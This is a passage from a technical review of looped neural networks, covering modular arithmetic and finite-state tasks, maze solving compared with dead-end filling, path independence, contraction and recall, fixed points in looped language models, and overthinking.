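| Matched network extrapolates | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decoupled network extrapolates | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Both designs did much better with composite moduli than with prime ones. The number of facts to learn does not explain this, because the matched network succeeded with a modulus of 50, which has 2,450 combinations of running value and input, but failed with a modulus of 19, which has 342.

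Merging isn't necessary for extrapolation, since the matched network also succeeded with 11. More merging doesn't always help either, because the decoupled network failed with 50 but succeeded with 25, where far fewer inputs merge anything. The table covers only three primes and records each result only as a success or failure, so it supports a general tendency but not a precise rule.

The tendency is also weaker in other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested finite-state machines in which each input selects one of 8 or 16 functions. In some machines every function was a permutation, which never merges states, and in others only half were. The matched network extrapolated in all eight settings. The decoupled network extrapolated with 8 functions and failed with 16, whether all or half of them were permutations.

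### Right answers with unreadable steps

Compressibility also affects which intermediate values appear inside the network. With a modulus of 11, the logit lens found most of the running values in the matched network, as it had found the entities on knowledge graphs, whose relations are permutations. With a modulus of 50, the network still extrapolated, but the early running values were only weakly readable, and the correct ones became clear mainly near the last few steps.

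The decoupled network showed a similar gap on a finite-state machine with 16 states and 8 functions, half of them permutations. The final answer had a high probability, but many of the intermediate states had low probabilities at the positions where they should have appeared.

These results are consistent with the networks skipping unnecessary values, but they don't prove that the networks do so. The early values could be present in a format that the output layer cannot decode. A network might also store only the information it needs, such as which of the five pairs in the example above contains the running value. Probing for the pair instead of the exact value would test this second possibility.

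Another test would restrict the inputs to the 20 numbers between 1 and 49 that share no factor with 50. The rule would stay the same, but running values would never merge. A network that applies the rule at every step should do as well as before, while one that relies on merging should get worse.

Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a small transformer that does not loop. They trained it with CODI, which teaches a network to compute a fixed number of internal vectors before it answers, instead of writing out its reasoning. With a modulus of 50, the intermediate values were readable in chains of two or three steps, but only the last one or two were readable in chains of 4 to 31 steps. With a modulus of 41, which is prime, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

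Increasing the number of internal vectors from 1 to as many as 20 did not make more of the 31-step chain readable, so extra computation did not lead this network to carry out more of the intended steps. Two quite different kinds of network show the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the task rather than the loop.

### Mazes that are harder without being larger

Prefix sums and chains of look-ups get harder mainly by getting longer, but mazes can also get harder in other ways. Knutson and colleagues used this to test how far success on larger mazes carries over to mazes that are harder in those ways. Their paper first appeared in 2024, and the final version, from 2026, adds a retraining experiment and a systematic comparison with a known algorithm.

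The tests used two networks trained only on 9 × 9 mazes. One was Bansal and colleagues' maze network with recall and progressive loss. The other was an implicit network that Anil and colleagues published in 2022. An implicit network uses a numerical solver to search for a fixed point of its block and reads the answer from the result.

On larger mazes of the usual kind, Bansal and colleagues' network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 when it ran for 3,000 iterations. The implicit network was nearly perfect on mazes up to 59 × 59 and less accurate on bigger ones.

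Knutson and colleagues then changed the starting point. In the training mazes, the route always starts in a dead end, a cell with only one way out. When the start could be anywhere, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for Bansal and colleagues' network and from 100% to 94% for the implicit network. Some of these mazes still started in a dead end, so the averages understate the effect of starting elsewhere. Accuracy fell steadily as the starting cell's number of open neighbours rose from one to four.

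Putting a junction at the start of a maze seems like a minor change to a person, and it doesn't make the maze larger. But training never included such mazes, so nothing in it taught the networks to handle them. More iterations did not fix the failures, and the share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes. Some answers were wrong by only a pixel or two, often at or next to the start, while others lacked long stretches of the route.

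The other change added cycles, which are corridors that lead back to where they began. Knutson and colleagues generated ordinary mazes, then removed each remaining wall with a small probability. Accuracy dropped rapidly as this probability rose from 0 to 4%, and running for more than 30 iterations made no difference.

A maze with cycles can have several shortest routes, so a network could be marked wrong for choosing a different one from the stored solution. In the final version of the paper, any valid route of minimal length counts as correct.

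### Comparing the network with a known algorithm

Bansal and colleagues' network left the cycles in its answers, as dead-end filling does. Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with the network's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of cycles. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong.

Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence that two solvers use the same method than shared right answers are. Every correct method gives the same answer on a maze with a single route, but few methods would make the same mistakes on mazes with cycles.

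Dead-end filling solves mazes whose starting point has several open neighbours, but the network often doesn't. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that the network has learned the method only approximately.

The implicit network is harder to classify. Its answers mostly resembled those of dead-end filling, but in large mazes and mazes with many cycles it also erased parts of corridors that dead-end filling would have kept, so its exact agreement with that algorithm was low.

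### What more varied training changed

An obvious remedy is to include cycles in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9 × 9 mazes and varied the probability of removing a wall from 0 to 99%. They compared Bansal and colleagues' design with a simpler implicit network and an untied stack of 30 layers.

A removal probability of 1% greatly improved average accuracy across the test mazes, especially for Bansal and colleagues' design. A 9 × 9 maze without cycles has 25 cells and 16 walls that could be removed, so even this low probability would give about 15% of the training mazes at least one cycle. That is roughly 13,000 of the 90,000 mazes Knutson and colleagues trained on.

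However, the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes as the training data included more cycles. Bansal and colleagues' design still solved the larger cycle-free mazes perfectly when trained without cycles. The networks with more varied training solved a wider range of small mazes but lost much of their ability to extrapolate to larger ones.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the cycles may have led the networks to a different method, but could not identify one. The new networks' mistakes followed no clear pattern, and accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like those in training. One possible reason is that dead-end filling needs only local information, whereas choosing the shorter way around a cycle requires comparing the lengths of two routes. The training data varied only the cycles, not the starting points, so the experiment does not show whether more varied starting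 points would fix the other failure.

### Solving a maze without settling down

An algorithm normally stops changing its result once it has finished. Bansal and colleagues inferred that their networks with recall appear to converge to a fixed point, because the changes in the internal state shrank. Knutson and colleagues ran the released maze network for much longer and examined iterations 3,001 to 3,400 on 100 mazes of each size.

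The network's states were analyzed using topological data analysis, a set of methods for describing the shape of a collection of points. If the states form one tight cluster, the network has reached a fixed point. If they form two clusters and the network switches between them at each iteration, it is alternating between two states.

| Behaviour of Bansal and colleagues' network | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
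|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between two states | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Other patterns | 6 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The network almost never reached a fixed point, yet it solved all of these mazes. This is possible because the internal state contains far more numbers than the answer, so the output layer can turn different states into the same route. The result also fits the earlier measurements, because changes between iterations can shrink for a while and then level off above zero.

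The implicit network reached a fixed point on every maze tested but failed to solve some of the largest ones. Knutson and colleagues found no relationship between a network's long-run behavior and whether its answer was right. In practice, a loop set to stop when the state stops changing will never stop if the network alternates between two states.

### Why the failures count as goal misgeneralisation

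Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in new situations but does something other than what its designers intended, because the two behaviours coincided in training. The intended task here is to mark the shortest route. In a maze without cycles, filling in the dead ends and marking what remains gives the same result, so the training data fit both equally well. The results differ only when a maze contains a cycle.

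Knutson and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. Testing on larger mazes of the same kind cannot detect this, because the intended task and the one the networks learned have the same answers on those mazes too.

The term "goal misgeneralisation" fits the failures on cycles better than those on starting points. A network that carried out dead-end filling perfectly would handle a junction at the start, so the failures there look more like an ordinary gap in what the network learned. The paper's abstract presents goal misgeneralisation as a finding, but its conclusion presents it only as a possible cause.

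### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

Mazes and modular arithmetic show that a network can answer correctly without taking the intended steps. But a tool's failure to find those steps doesn't prove they are missing. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn, the language model with four looped layers, and found little sign of them.

Huginn was given 2,000 arithmetic questions with two operations, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and instructed to give only the answer. With 16 iterations, it answered 19% correctly. The main analysis used 67 of the correctly answered questions, in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits.

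After each iteration, Lu and colleagues ranked the possible output tokens by probability and recorded the ranks of the intermediate result and the answer. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, they tracked 6 and 7. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should have risen towards the top first and the 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few iterations, with the answer consistently ahead on average. In most examples, the two switched places around the sixth iteration, but the researchers did not explain why.

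The results also depended on the readout. Besides the logit lens, Lu and colleagues used a "coda lens", which passes the state through the model's last two layers before the output layer. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first looped layer, the logit lens produced many digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer". The main analysis therefore used each lens only at the layer where it gave sensible output.

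Lu and colleagues also tested whether more iterations helped Huginn on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32, and was 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict marking. Extra iterations were therefore a poor substitute for written steps on these problems, and this result does not depend on any lens.

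### How the readout and the training could hide the steps

One of the two explanations Sesodia and colleagues offer for the weak signal is the readout method, since Lu and colleagues trained no probes. In most runs of Sesodia and colleagues' own networks, probes could read intermediate nodes that the logit lens never showed.

The other explanation is that the networks were trained differently. Huginn's training draws a new number of iterations at each update and backpropagates through only the last eight. Sesodia and colleagues trained each of their networks with one fixed number, so the network could spread its steps over a known number of iterations. But a random number might not prevent ordered steps by itself, because Liang and colleagues also trained their decoupled network with random numbers of iterations, and its entities still became readable one after another.

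The questions may also have made the steps hard to detect. Each of Huginn's iterations contains four layers, so the model could perform both operations in one iteration, and a reading taken once per iteration would then show both results at once. Some questions don't require the intermediate result that Lu and colleagues looked for. For example, a model can solve (5 + 1) + 1 by adding the two 1s first, without computing 6.

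None of this shows that Huginn reasons step by step. Sesodia and colleagues did not test Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, and their own networks have at most about 26 million. They note that their task has a correct node at every step and that their training covers every number of hops, and they do not claim that similar steps appear without those conditions. Lu and colleagues write that their results do not rule out hidden reasoning, and they recommend activation patching as a next test.

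### What would show that a network has learned an algorithm

To establish that a network runs a particular algorithm step by step, researchers need to find the algorithm's intermediate values in the right order, show that later computation uses them, and check that the network still behaves like the algorithm when something other than problem length changes.

Looking for intermediate values in order works best on tasks where every value matters, such as permutations or arithmetic with a prime modulus. On a compressible task, a missing early value may only mean that the network can reach the answer without it. The values don't have to appear one per iteration, but they should appear in an order that the intended algorithm would produce and other plausible methods would not.

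Testing whether the network uses a value requires changing that value and predicting the exact result. Compressible tasks can also make this test misleading. In the example with M = 10, replacing the running value 2 with 7 just before the input 4 should leave the answer unchanged, because both lead to 9. The unchanged answer would suggest that the network ignores the value, even if it follows the rule. The experimenter needs two values that still lead to different answers after the remaining inputs. Such a pair always exists in knowledge graphs whose relations are permutations, which makes Liang and colleagues' swaps on them easier to interpret.

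The third kind of evidence depends on which algorithm the researchers have in mind. Knutson and colleagues take learning an algorithm to mean learning "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". By that standard, dead-end filling qualifies only if the task excludes mazes with cycles. A claim that a network has learned an algorithm therefore has to specify the range of problems it covers. The network should be correct within that range and make the same mistakes as the algorithm outside it.

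Liang and colleagues' matched network on the knowledge graph comes close to meeting these standards. Its entities appear in order, and swapping them changes the next entity as predicted, even a few hops beyond the training range. The main remaining test would use short walks of a different kind, such as ones that repeat one relation many times or keep returning to the same entity. A network that applies each relation to the current entity should handle these walks as well as any others if it has learned the facts they use.

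## Fixed points, path independence and stability

A looped network can reach a correct answer and then lose it if it runs for too many iterations. One proposal is that a loop is safe to extend if it converges to a state that depends only on the input. Further iterations then leave the state unchanged, and the final answer doesn't depend on the starting state or on early disturbances.

### When a loop has to settle

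A loop is certain to settle if its block is a contraction, which means that the block always brings two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. For an input e and any two states h and h′,

|F(h, e) − F(h′, e)| ≤ K |h − h′|, with K < 1.

Consider a block that works on a single number, F(h, x) = h/2 + x. It halves the gap between any two states, so K is 1/2. With the input x = 3, two very different starting states end up in the same place:

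| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.81 |
| Starting from 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 |
| Gap | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Both runs approach 6, which is the fixed point because 6/2 + 3 = 6. For any input x, the fixed point is 2x. It is the only one, because the block brings any two different states closer together, whereas two fixed points would stay the same distance apart.

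After t iterations, the distance to the fixed point is at most K^t times the original distance. Reducing it a thousandfold takes 10 iterations with K = 0.5 and about 690 with K = 0.99.

A loop can settle at a wrong answer. If the task were to output 3x, this loop would still settle at 6 instead of 9 for x = 3, and more iterations would not help. A loop can also settle at a state that doesn't depend on the input. For example, repeatedly applying the block F(h) = h/2 + 1 approaches 2 from every starting state. If the input enters only as the starting state, as in a network without recall, the loop approaches 2 whether the input was 0 or 10.

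Trained networks can settle at wrong answers too, as Knutson and colleagues' implicit network did on some large mazes.

### The path independence hypothesis

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studies path independence, a weaker condition than contraction. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. That behaviour may be a fixed point or a repeating cycle. The block h/2 + 1 is path independent, but h + 1 is not, because its state always depends on its starting value and the number of iterations.

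They hypothesize that, among networks that fit the training data, path-independent ones make better use of extra iterations. Such a network needs recall, because without it the final state could not depend on the input.

To measure path independence, they defined the asymptotic alignment score. For two inputs, the calculation is:

1. Run the network on each input from its usual starting state and save the two final states.
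2. Run it on each input again, this time starting from the other input's final state.
3. For each input, compare the directions of the two final states using cosine similarity, then average the results.

A score of 1 means that the final states of the two runs point in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a state, so two states that differ only in size still score 1.

The main experiments used convolutional networks trained on 32-bit prefix sums and 9 × 9 mazes. As a check on the score, the researchers also searched for the starting state that would lead each network furthest from its usual final state:

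| Network and task | Score | Accuracy | Score from the worst start | Accuracy from the worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, 13 × 13 mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent, 13 × 13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent, 64-bit strings | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path independent, 64-bit strings | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The search ruined the low-scoring networks' answers but did not affect the other networks, so the score seems to measure what it should.

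Anil and colleagues then compared networks with different depths, learning rates and training methods. Networks with higher scores were more accurate when run for far more iterations than in training, up to 512 on prefix sums. The same was true of networks that classified blurred digits, inverted matrices or copied values attached to the links of a graph.

### Changing path independence directly

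A correlation across networks could have another cause, for example that some networks trained better than others. The researchers therefore retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence.

Starting half of the training examples from random noise instead of zeros raised the alignment score and improved accuracy, including on longer strings. Randomly varying the number of iterations also improved both. Penalising the network for reaching similar final states from different starting states lowered both the score and the accuracy.

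When networks trained with only six iterations started from noise, they did poorly after six iterations at test time, but with many more they became perfect on strings of the training length and nearly perfect on 64-bit strings. They had apparently learned an operation that they needed to repeat more than six times.

These interventions are better evidence than the correlation, but they don't isolate path independence. Varying the number of iterations also trains a network to be correct at several stopping points, which helped in Kuo and colleagues' experiments. The penalty might harm a network simply by competing with the task during training.

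The experiments also show that a network can be path independent without reaching a fixed point. One maze network settled into a small repeating cycle when run normally and into a different one when run with a numerical fixed-point solver, but it solved more than 99.9% of mazes either way. The states within a cycle differed by at most about 1.5% of their overall size, evidently too little to change the answer.

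Path independence was also associated with correctness on individual problems. In the prefix-sum networks trained partly from noise, correct answers mostly had high path-independence scores, and low scores mostly came from inputs on which the state never settled. A user could therefore run a network from a few different starting states and distrust the answer if the final states differ. This check does not require knowing the correct answer, but it cannot detect an error when the network settles on the same wrong answer from each starting state.

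### Predicting which seeds will extrapolate

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test of path independence. They trained three sets of 16 looped transformers, varying only the random seed within each set. They then measured each network on inputs of up to 32 elements, the longest in training, and checked how well each measurement predicted accuracy on longer inputs.

Their main predictor was frontier completion, how much of a 32-element input the network solves within the scheduled number of iterations. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a measurement put the networks in exactly the right order and −1 in exactly the reverse order. Some entries are missing because the measurement did not apply.

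| Measurement | S4, logarithmic budget | A5, n iterations | Parity, n iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier speed | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Frontier completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of the block's local effect in successive iterations | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence (alignment score) | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

A frontier measure had the strongest correlation in every set. With 16 networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be clearly different from zero, so the path independence results for S4 and parity are consistent with no relationship.

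On A5, the more path-independent networks did worse. This may be because most A5 networks never got past the second position, and a network that has stopped making progress can still settle at the same wrong state from any start. The S4 result fits the experiment in which an S4 network kept almost all the answers inserted from another input. That network was clearly path dependent, yet it had a working frontier.

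The comparison does not refute the original hypothesis, which is about networks that already fit the training data and then run for much longer. Many of the A5 networks had not learned the task, and all the networks ran only for their scheduled number of iterations. A measure of whether a network finishes on schedule has an obvious advantage in predicting accuracy when the network runs for that schedule.

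The paper's main text gives the test lengths as 64 and 128, but an appendix gives them as 32 and 64. If the appendix is right, the predictor and part of the outcome were measured at the same length, which would inflate the correlations for frontier completion.

The two studies also compare different things. Anil and colleagues varied the training settings, which can produce large differences in stability. For networks trained in the same way, it seems more useful to ask how far the computation gets.

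### Building a block that contracts

Most looped networks can learn blocks that do not contract. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare found that most of the trained layers in Bansal and colleagues' prefix-sum design could enlarge the state. Repeating such layers can make the state's values grow too large for the computer to represent.

Their alternative limits the Lipschitz constant of each part of the block, which is the most that part can stretch the difference between two states. If one layer stretches differences by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, together they stretch them by at most K₁K₂. Keeping every factor below 1 therefore makes the whole block a contraction, which has a single fixed point for each input.

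The researchers divide each convolution's weights by an estimate of the most that convolution can stretch its input. Recall doesn't need this limit because it adds the same quantity to both states, which leaves their difference unchanged.

A standard skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layers B have a limit of 0.9, the sum h + B(h) has a limit of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The new design instead uses a weighted average, (1 − γ)h + γB(h), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

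Strong contraction would be a problem on long strings. In a convolutional network, the effect of the first bit may take 100 iterations to reach the last position, and each iteration multiplies it by at most K. With K = 0.9, at most about 0.003% of the effect arrives, compared with up to 37% when K = 0.99. The researchers therefore aim for a K just below 1.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The researchers use a reshaped matrix of the convolution's weights to estimate how much the convolution can stretch its input, and this estimate can be too low. For example, a kernel with three weights of 0.577 has an estimated maximum stretch of 1, but it turns a long row of 1s into a row of 1.73s. The researchers describe their Lipschitz constant as approximate.

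The constrained networks were much more reliable at small sizes. The researchers trained 30 networks of each design on 32-bit strings, with 32 channels instead of Bansal and colleagues' 400. On 512-bit strings, 28 of the constrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with two of the others. Since the number of parameters in a convolution grows with the square of its width, using fewer channels reduces the parameter count by a factor of roughly 150. For some tasks the reduction is about a thousandfold.

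Bansal and colleagues' wider networks already averaged 97% on this test, so the gain is more in network size and reliability than in peak accuracy. Not all of the gain comes from contraction. The new design also changes the activation function, which improved the older design on its own, and adds batch normalisation and bias terms.

Contraction did not ensure that a network learned a useful method either. When trained on 9 × 9 mazes, the constrained networks often found trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers trained them on 17 × 17 mazes. On chess puzzles, the constrained networks' best performance was about the same as the older design's.

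The researchers also tried the travelling salesperson problem, in which the network must find a short tour through a set of cities. A network trained on 15 cities with 45 iterations produced tours averaging 6.02 in length on 30 cities with 120 iterations. Random tours averaged 15.0, but always going to the nearest unvisited city gave 3.50.

### Why recall matters for fixed points

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, by Asher Labovich, sets out three properties that a loop needs if it is to run indefinitely without losing its answer:

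- **Reachability:** states near the fixed point must move towards it, or small rounding errors will push the loop away.
- **Dependence on the input:** different problems must lead to suitably different fixed points.
- **Geometry:** a broad range of parameter values must give the first two properties, so that training can find them easily.

Loops without recall have trouble making their fixed points depend on the input, because those points solve F(h) = h, which doesn't contain the input. Labovich proves, under a mild technical assumption, that these fixed points are almost always isolated from one another. The input can only determine which of them the loop reaches.

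That restriction matters less for these tasks because their answers are discrete. A network with two stable states at each of 32 positions would have 2^32 fixed points, enough for every possible 32-bit answer.

Learning to choose the right fixed point is the harder problem. Near a reachable fixed point, each iteration shrinks the effect of a small change in the starting state. In the one-dimensional example with K = 1/2, 30 iterations reduce the effect to about a billionth of its original size. Training uses such effects to compute parameter updates, so the updates contain very little information about how the answer should depend on the input.

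With recall, the equation becomes F(h, e) = h, and its solution can vary smoothly with the input. For the block h/2 + x, the fixed point is 2x, so it changes by two when x changes by one, however many iterations have run.

### What outer normalisation adds

Recall alone does not ensure that the network can reach a fixed point. In several dimensions, this depends on the spectral radius, which describes how much repeated iterations enlarge or shrink small displacements from the fixed point. If the spectral radius is below 1, these displacements die out.

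Outer normalisation rescales the state after the network updates it. Labovich measured its effect on sudoku networks that had converged. One-layer networks with this normalisation had a spectral radius between 0.89 and 0.96. Removing the normalisation from the calculation, while keeping the same states, raised the radius to between 4 and 39.

Stability also depends on where recall is applied. Labovich compared the usual design, in which the recalled input becomes part of the state, with "internal" recall, in which it affects only the update that the layers add. In a simplified one-dimensional version, let g be the fraction of the old state that recall passes on, and a the layer's response. Each iteration multiplies a displacement by (1 + a)g in the usual design and by 1 + ag with internal recall. If g is 0.5 and a starts near 0, these factors start near 0.5 and 1, so the usual design begins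 well inside the stable range and internal recall begins at its edge. Outer normalisation offsets much of this disadvantage.

The main experiments trained one-layer transformers with at most 30 iterations and tested them at 500. The test problems were chess puzzles with higher ratings than those in training, sudokus that were harder for a solver, and 512-bit strings instead of 32-bit ones. The table gives the best average over ten seeds for each group of designs.

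| Design | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Recall, no outer normalisation | 36.8% | 21.3% | 95.6% |
| Recall and outer normalisation | 41.3% | 34.7% | 99.9% |
| 15 untied layers | 40.5% | 0.2% | – |

Recall helped on every task. Each row of the table shows only the best setting, which makes the benefit of outer normalisation look more uniform than it is. With the usual form of recall, the best sudoku network reached 21.3% without outer normalisation and 16.8% with it; the 34.7% result came from internal recall.

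The prefix-sum result also fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that attention to distant positions makes looped transformers fail on long strings. Labovich's transformers could attend only within a window of five positions, and the best ones solved nearly all 512-bit strings. However, they also differed from Zhang and colleagues' transformers in how they were trained.

Convergence and accuracy often came apart. Labovich checked five sudokus for each network and compared the results with accuracy on the hard test set:

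| One-layer sudoku network | Learning rate | Inputs that converged | Accuracy on hard sudokus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal recall, outer normalisation | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | 37.1% |
| Usual recall, no outer normalisation | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
| Usual recall, no outer normalisation | 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |
| Internal recall, no outer normalisation | 0.001 | 0 of 5 | 1.6% |

The most accurate network converged on fewer than half of the inputs, while one that usually converged solved no hard sudokus. Five inputs are too few to estimate convergence rates precisely, but the third row clearly shows a stable loop that gives wrong answers. Labovich therefore treats the three properties as necessary but not sufficient. The analysis is also local, so it does not show that a loop will get close enough to a good fixed point to converge to it.

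### Networks that extrapolate without recall

Kohli and colleagues' transformers, Liang and colleagues' decoupled network and the 2021 convolutional networks all extrapolated without recall, which seems to conflict with these results.

The conflict is partly due to when the answer is read. Labovich's argument concerns the state a loop reaches if it runs indefinitely, and the tests read the answer after 500 iterations. A network without recall can keep the input in its state for a limited time, so it can give the right answer if it finishes the computation before that information is lost. The networks that extrapolated without recall ran for far fewer iterations, and the researchers often chose the number by trying several.

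Other evidence supports this account. Bansal and colleagues' networks without recall solved most 48-bit strings before deteriorating, and entities in the decoupled network soon became unusable. A test at iteration 500 would not have shown what these networks could do earlier.

Networks without recall still do worse when their output is read at an earlier iteration. Even at their best iteration, Bansal and colleagues' networks without recall solved few 512-bit strings, while those with recall solved nearly all of them. A long problem needs many iterations, and a network without recall has to preserve the input through all of them. Recall may therefore be unnecessary for modest extrapolation but very important for extrapolating much further.

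A direct test would check the outputs of Labovich's networks without recall after every iteration. If the networks solved hard problems early and then lost the answers, their low scores would be explained by reading the outputs too late. If they never solved those problems, the cause would be what they had learned.

### Language models that settle into a cycle

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) looked for fixed points in much larger networks: the looped models Huginn, Ouro and Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model.

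When a block of several layers reaches a fixed point, the state can still change from layer to layer. Suppose one layer computes h/2 + 3 and the next subtracts 1. Starting from 4, the first layer outputs 5 and the second returns it to 4, so each layer's output is the same in every iteration. Bansal and colleagues' maze network, by contrast, alternated between two states from one iteration to the next.

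Blayney and colleagues ran the models for 128 iterations on 256 maths problems. Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae settled quickly into cycles, and each layer's attention pattern became nearly constant. Ouro's state kept drifting. In a separate check on Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did not approach a fixed point, rising to 0.14% with a long opening instruction. The exact rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by eye.

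Ouro is the only one of the four without recall. To see whether this could explain the drift, the researchers built untrained 12-layer models with different kinds of normalisation. None was stable without recall. Most were stable with it, but the model with Ouro's arrangement was not. One unstable design appeared to have converged when measured by cosine similarity, because its state had grown so large that each update barely changed its direction.

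Another experiment varied stability more directly, using small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state carries over directly to the next iteration. All the versions had recall and were trained with eight iterations on average and never more than 16.

With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the model predicted text less well once it ran beyond its training range. With ρ = 0.25, the state and prediction quality stayed steady, and the layers kept the same attention behaviour through 128 iterations. Recall was therefore not enough to make the loop stable. Earlier results for the larger models are similar, with Ouro getting worse beyond its training range and Huginn staying the same or improving.

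If performance stays steady as the model runs longer, the extra iterations do no harm but bring no benefit. More iterations can help only while the state is still changing in a useful way. Once every layer repeats the same operation on the same state, the model cannot make further progress on an unfinished problem. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling into a cycle helps or restricts reasoning.

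## Overthinking and the choice of when to stop

If a looped network doesn't reliably settle on the right answer, the user has to decide how many iterations to run before reading its output. The network needs enough iterations to finish the problem, but running more can make it lose a correct answer it had already reached.

A network overthinks an input when its answer gets worse with further iterations. Showing this requires comparing outputs from the same run at different iterations, because a wrong final answer can also have other causes.

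| Situation | Does the right answer ever appear? | Effect of running longer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few iterations | Not yet | The answer becomes right |
| Input too long for the learned method | No | The answer stays wrong |
| Harmless surplus | Yes | The answer stays right |
| Overthinking | Yes | The answer becomes wrong |

Average accuracy can hide overthinking. If extra iterations correct 10% of the answers and spoil 5%, accuracy rises by five points despite the overthinking. The gap between the best iteration and the chosen one can also mislead, because it includes stopping too early as well as too late. Kuo and colleagues' networks often had the right answer at some iteration but not at their stopping point, and that iteration may have come before or after they stopped.

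Overthinking takes at least two forms. In one, the network still applies the rule correctly but runs past the answer to the next value in the chain. For example, Wu and colleagues' networks that were scored on every hop continued to the ninth node of an eight-hop question. In the other, the state deteriorates until the output no longer matches any step. The early convolutional networks probably failed this way, since giving them the input again at every iteration largely fixed the problem on strings and mazes.

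"Overthinking" also has an older and broader meaning. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, first posted in 2018, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) applied the word to ordinary image classifiers with many untied layers. They attached six extra classifiers at intermediate depths and said that a network overthinks an image whenever one of these is already correct. By that definition, the networks wasted computation on up to about 95% of images. In up to about half of a network's errors, an intermediate classifier had been right. Only this second, "destructive" effect counts as overthinking here.

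### A margin that rises, peaks and falls

Kohli and colleagues tracked the decline in their knowledge-graph networks by measuring a margin after every iteration. The output layer gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The network answers correctly when the margin is above zero.

In every network measured, the margin rose to a peak and then fell steadily as the loop continued, on questions with few hops as well as many. Questions with more hops had lower peaks, so their margins could fall less before the answer became wrong. For example, if the margin falls by 0.5 per iteration after its peak, a question whose margin peaks at 10 keeps its correct answer for almost 20 more iterations, while one whose margin peaks at 3 loses it after six.

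The margin fell much more slowly in the network trained with a random number of iterations than in those trained with a fixed six, seven or eight. In repeated runs, networks trained with a fixed number generally lost accuracy when they ran for too long, although one trained with eight iterations did not. All three trained with a random number kept their accuracy.

Kohli and colleagues also use "overthinking" for the point at which the random network stops improving. This plateau does not fit the definition above, because the network has not lost any answers. It may instead have reached questions too deep for its method.

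Extra iterations can help a network solve deeper questions without later making it worse. Of Kohli and colleagues' five runs with ordinary starting weights, three solved deeper questions with more iterations but then deteriorated. A fourth also solved deeper questions but stayed stable.

Kohli and colleagues mention only briefly that recall did not solve the problem on this task, although it did for the convolutional networks on strings and mazes. One possible reason is that recall restores only the question, which contains neither the facts nor the current entity. If the network loses the current entity, it has to repeat the earlier hops to recover it.

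### Why a nearly still state can lose the answer

A looped network's answer can still go wrong after its state has almost stopped changing. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in image classification. They trained looped convolutional networks using 30 loop iterations on images with a little added noise, then ran them for up to 100 iterations on heavily corrupted images.

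One design, Conv-GRU, uses learned gates to control how much of its old state it keeps, and it receives the encoded image again at every iteration. After more than 20 iterations, the change in its state between iterations approached zero. But its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the correct answers, kept rising, and its accuracy on corrupted images fell.

Tran and colleagues do not explain how this happened. If the state had reached an exact fixed point, the output would have stopped changing and the loss would have levelled off. The loss kept rising, which suggests that the state was still moving by amounts that looked negligible on the plot.

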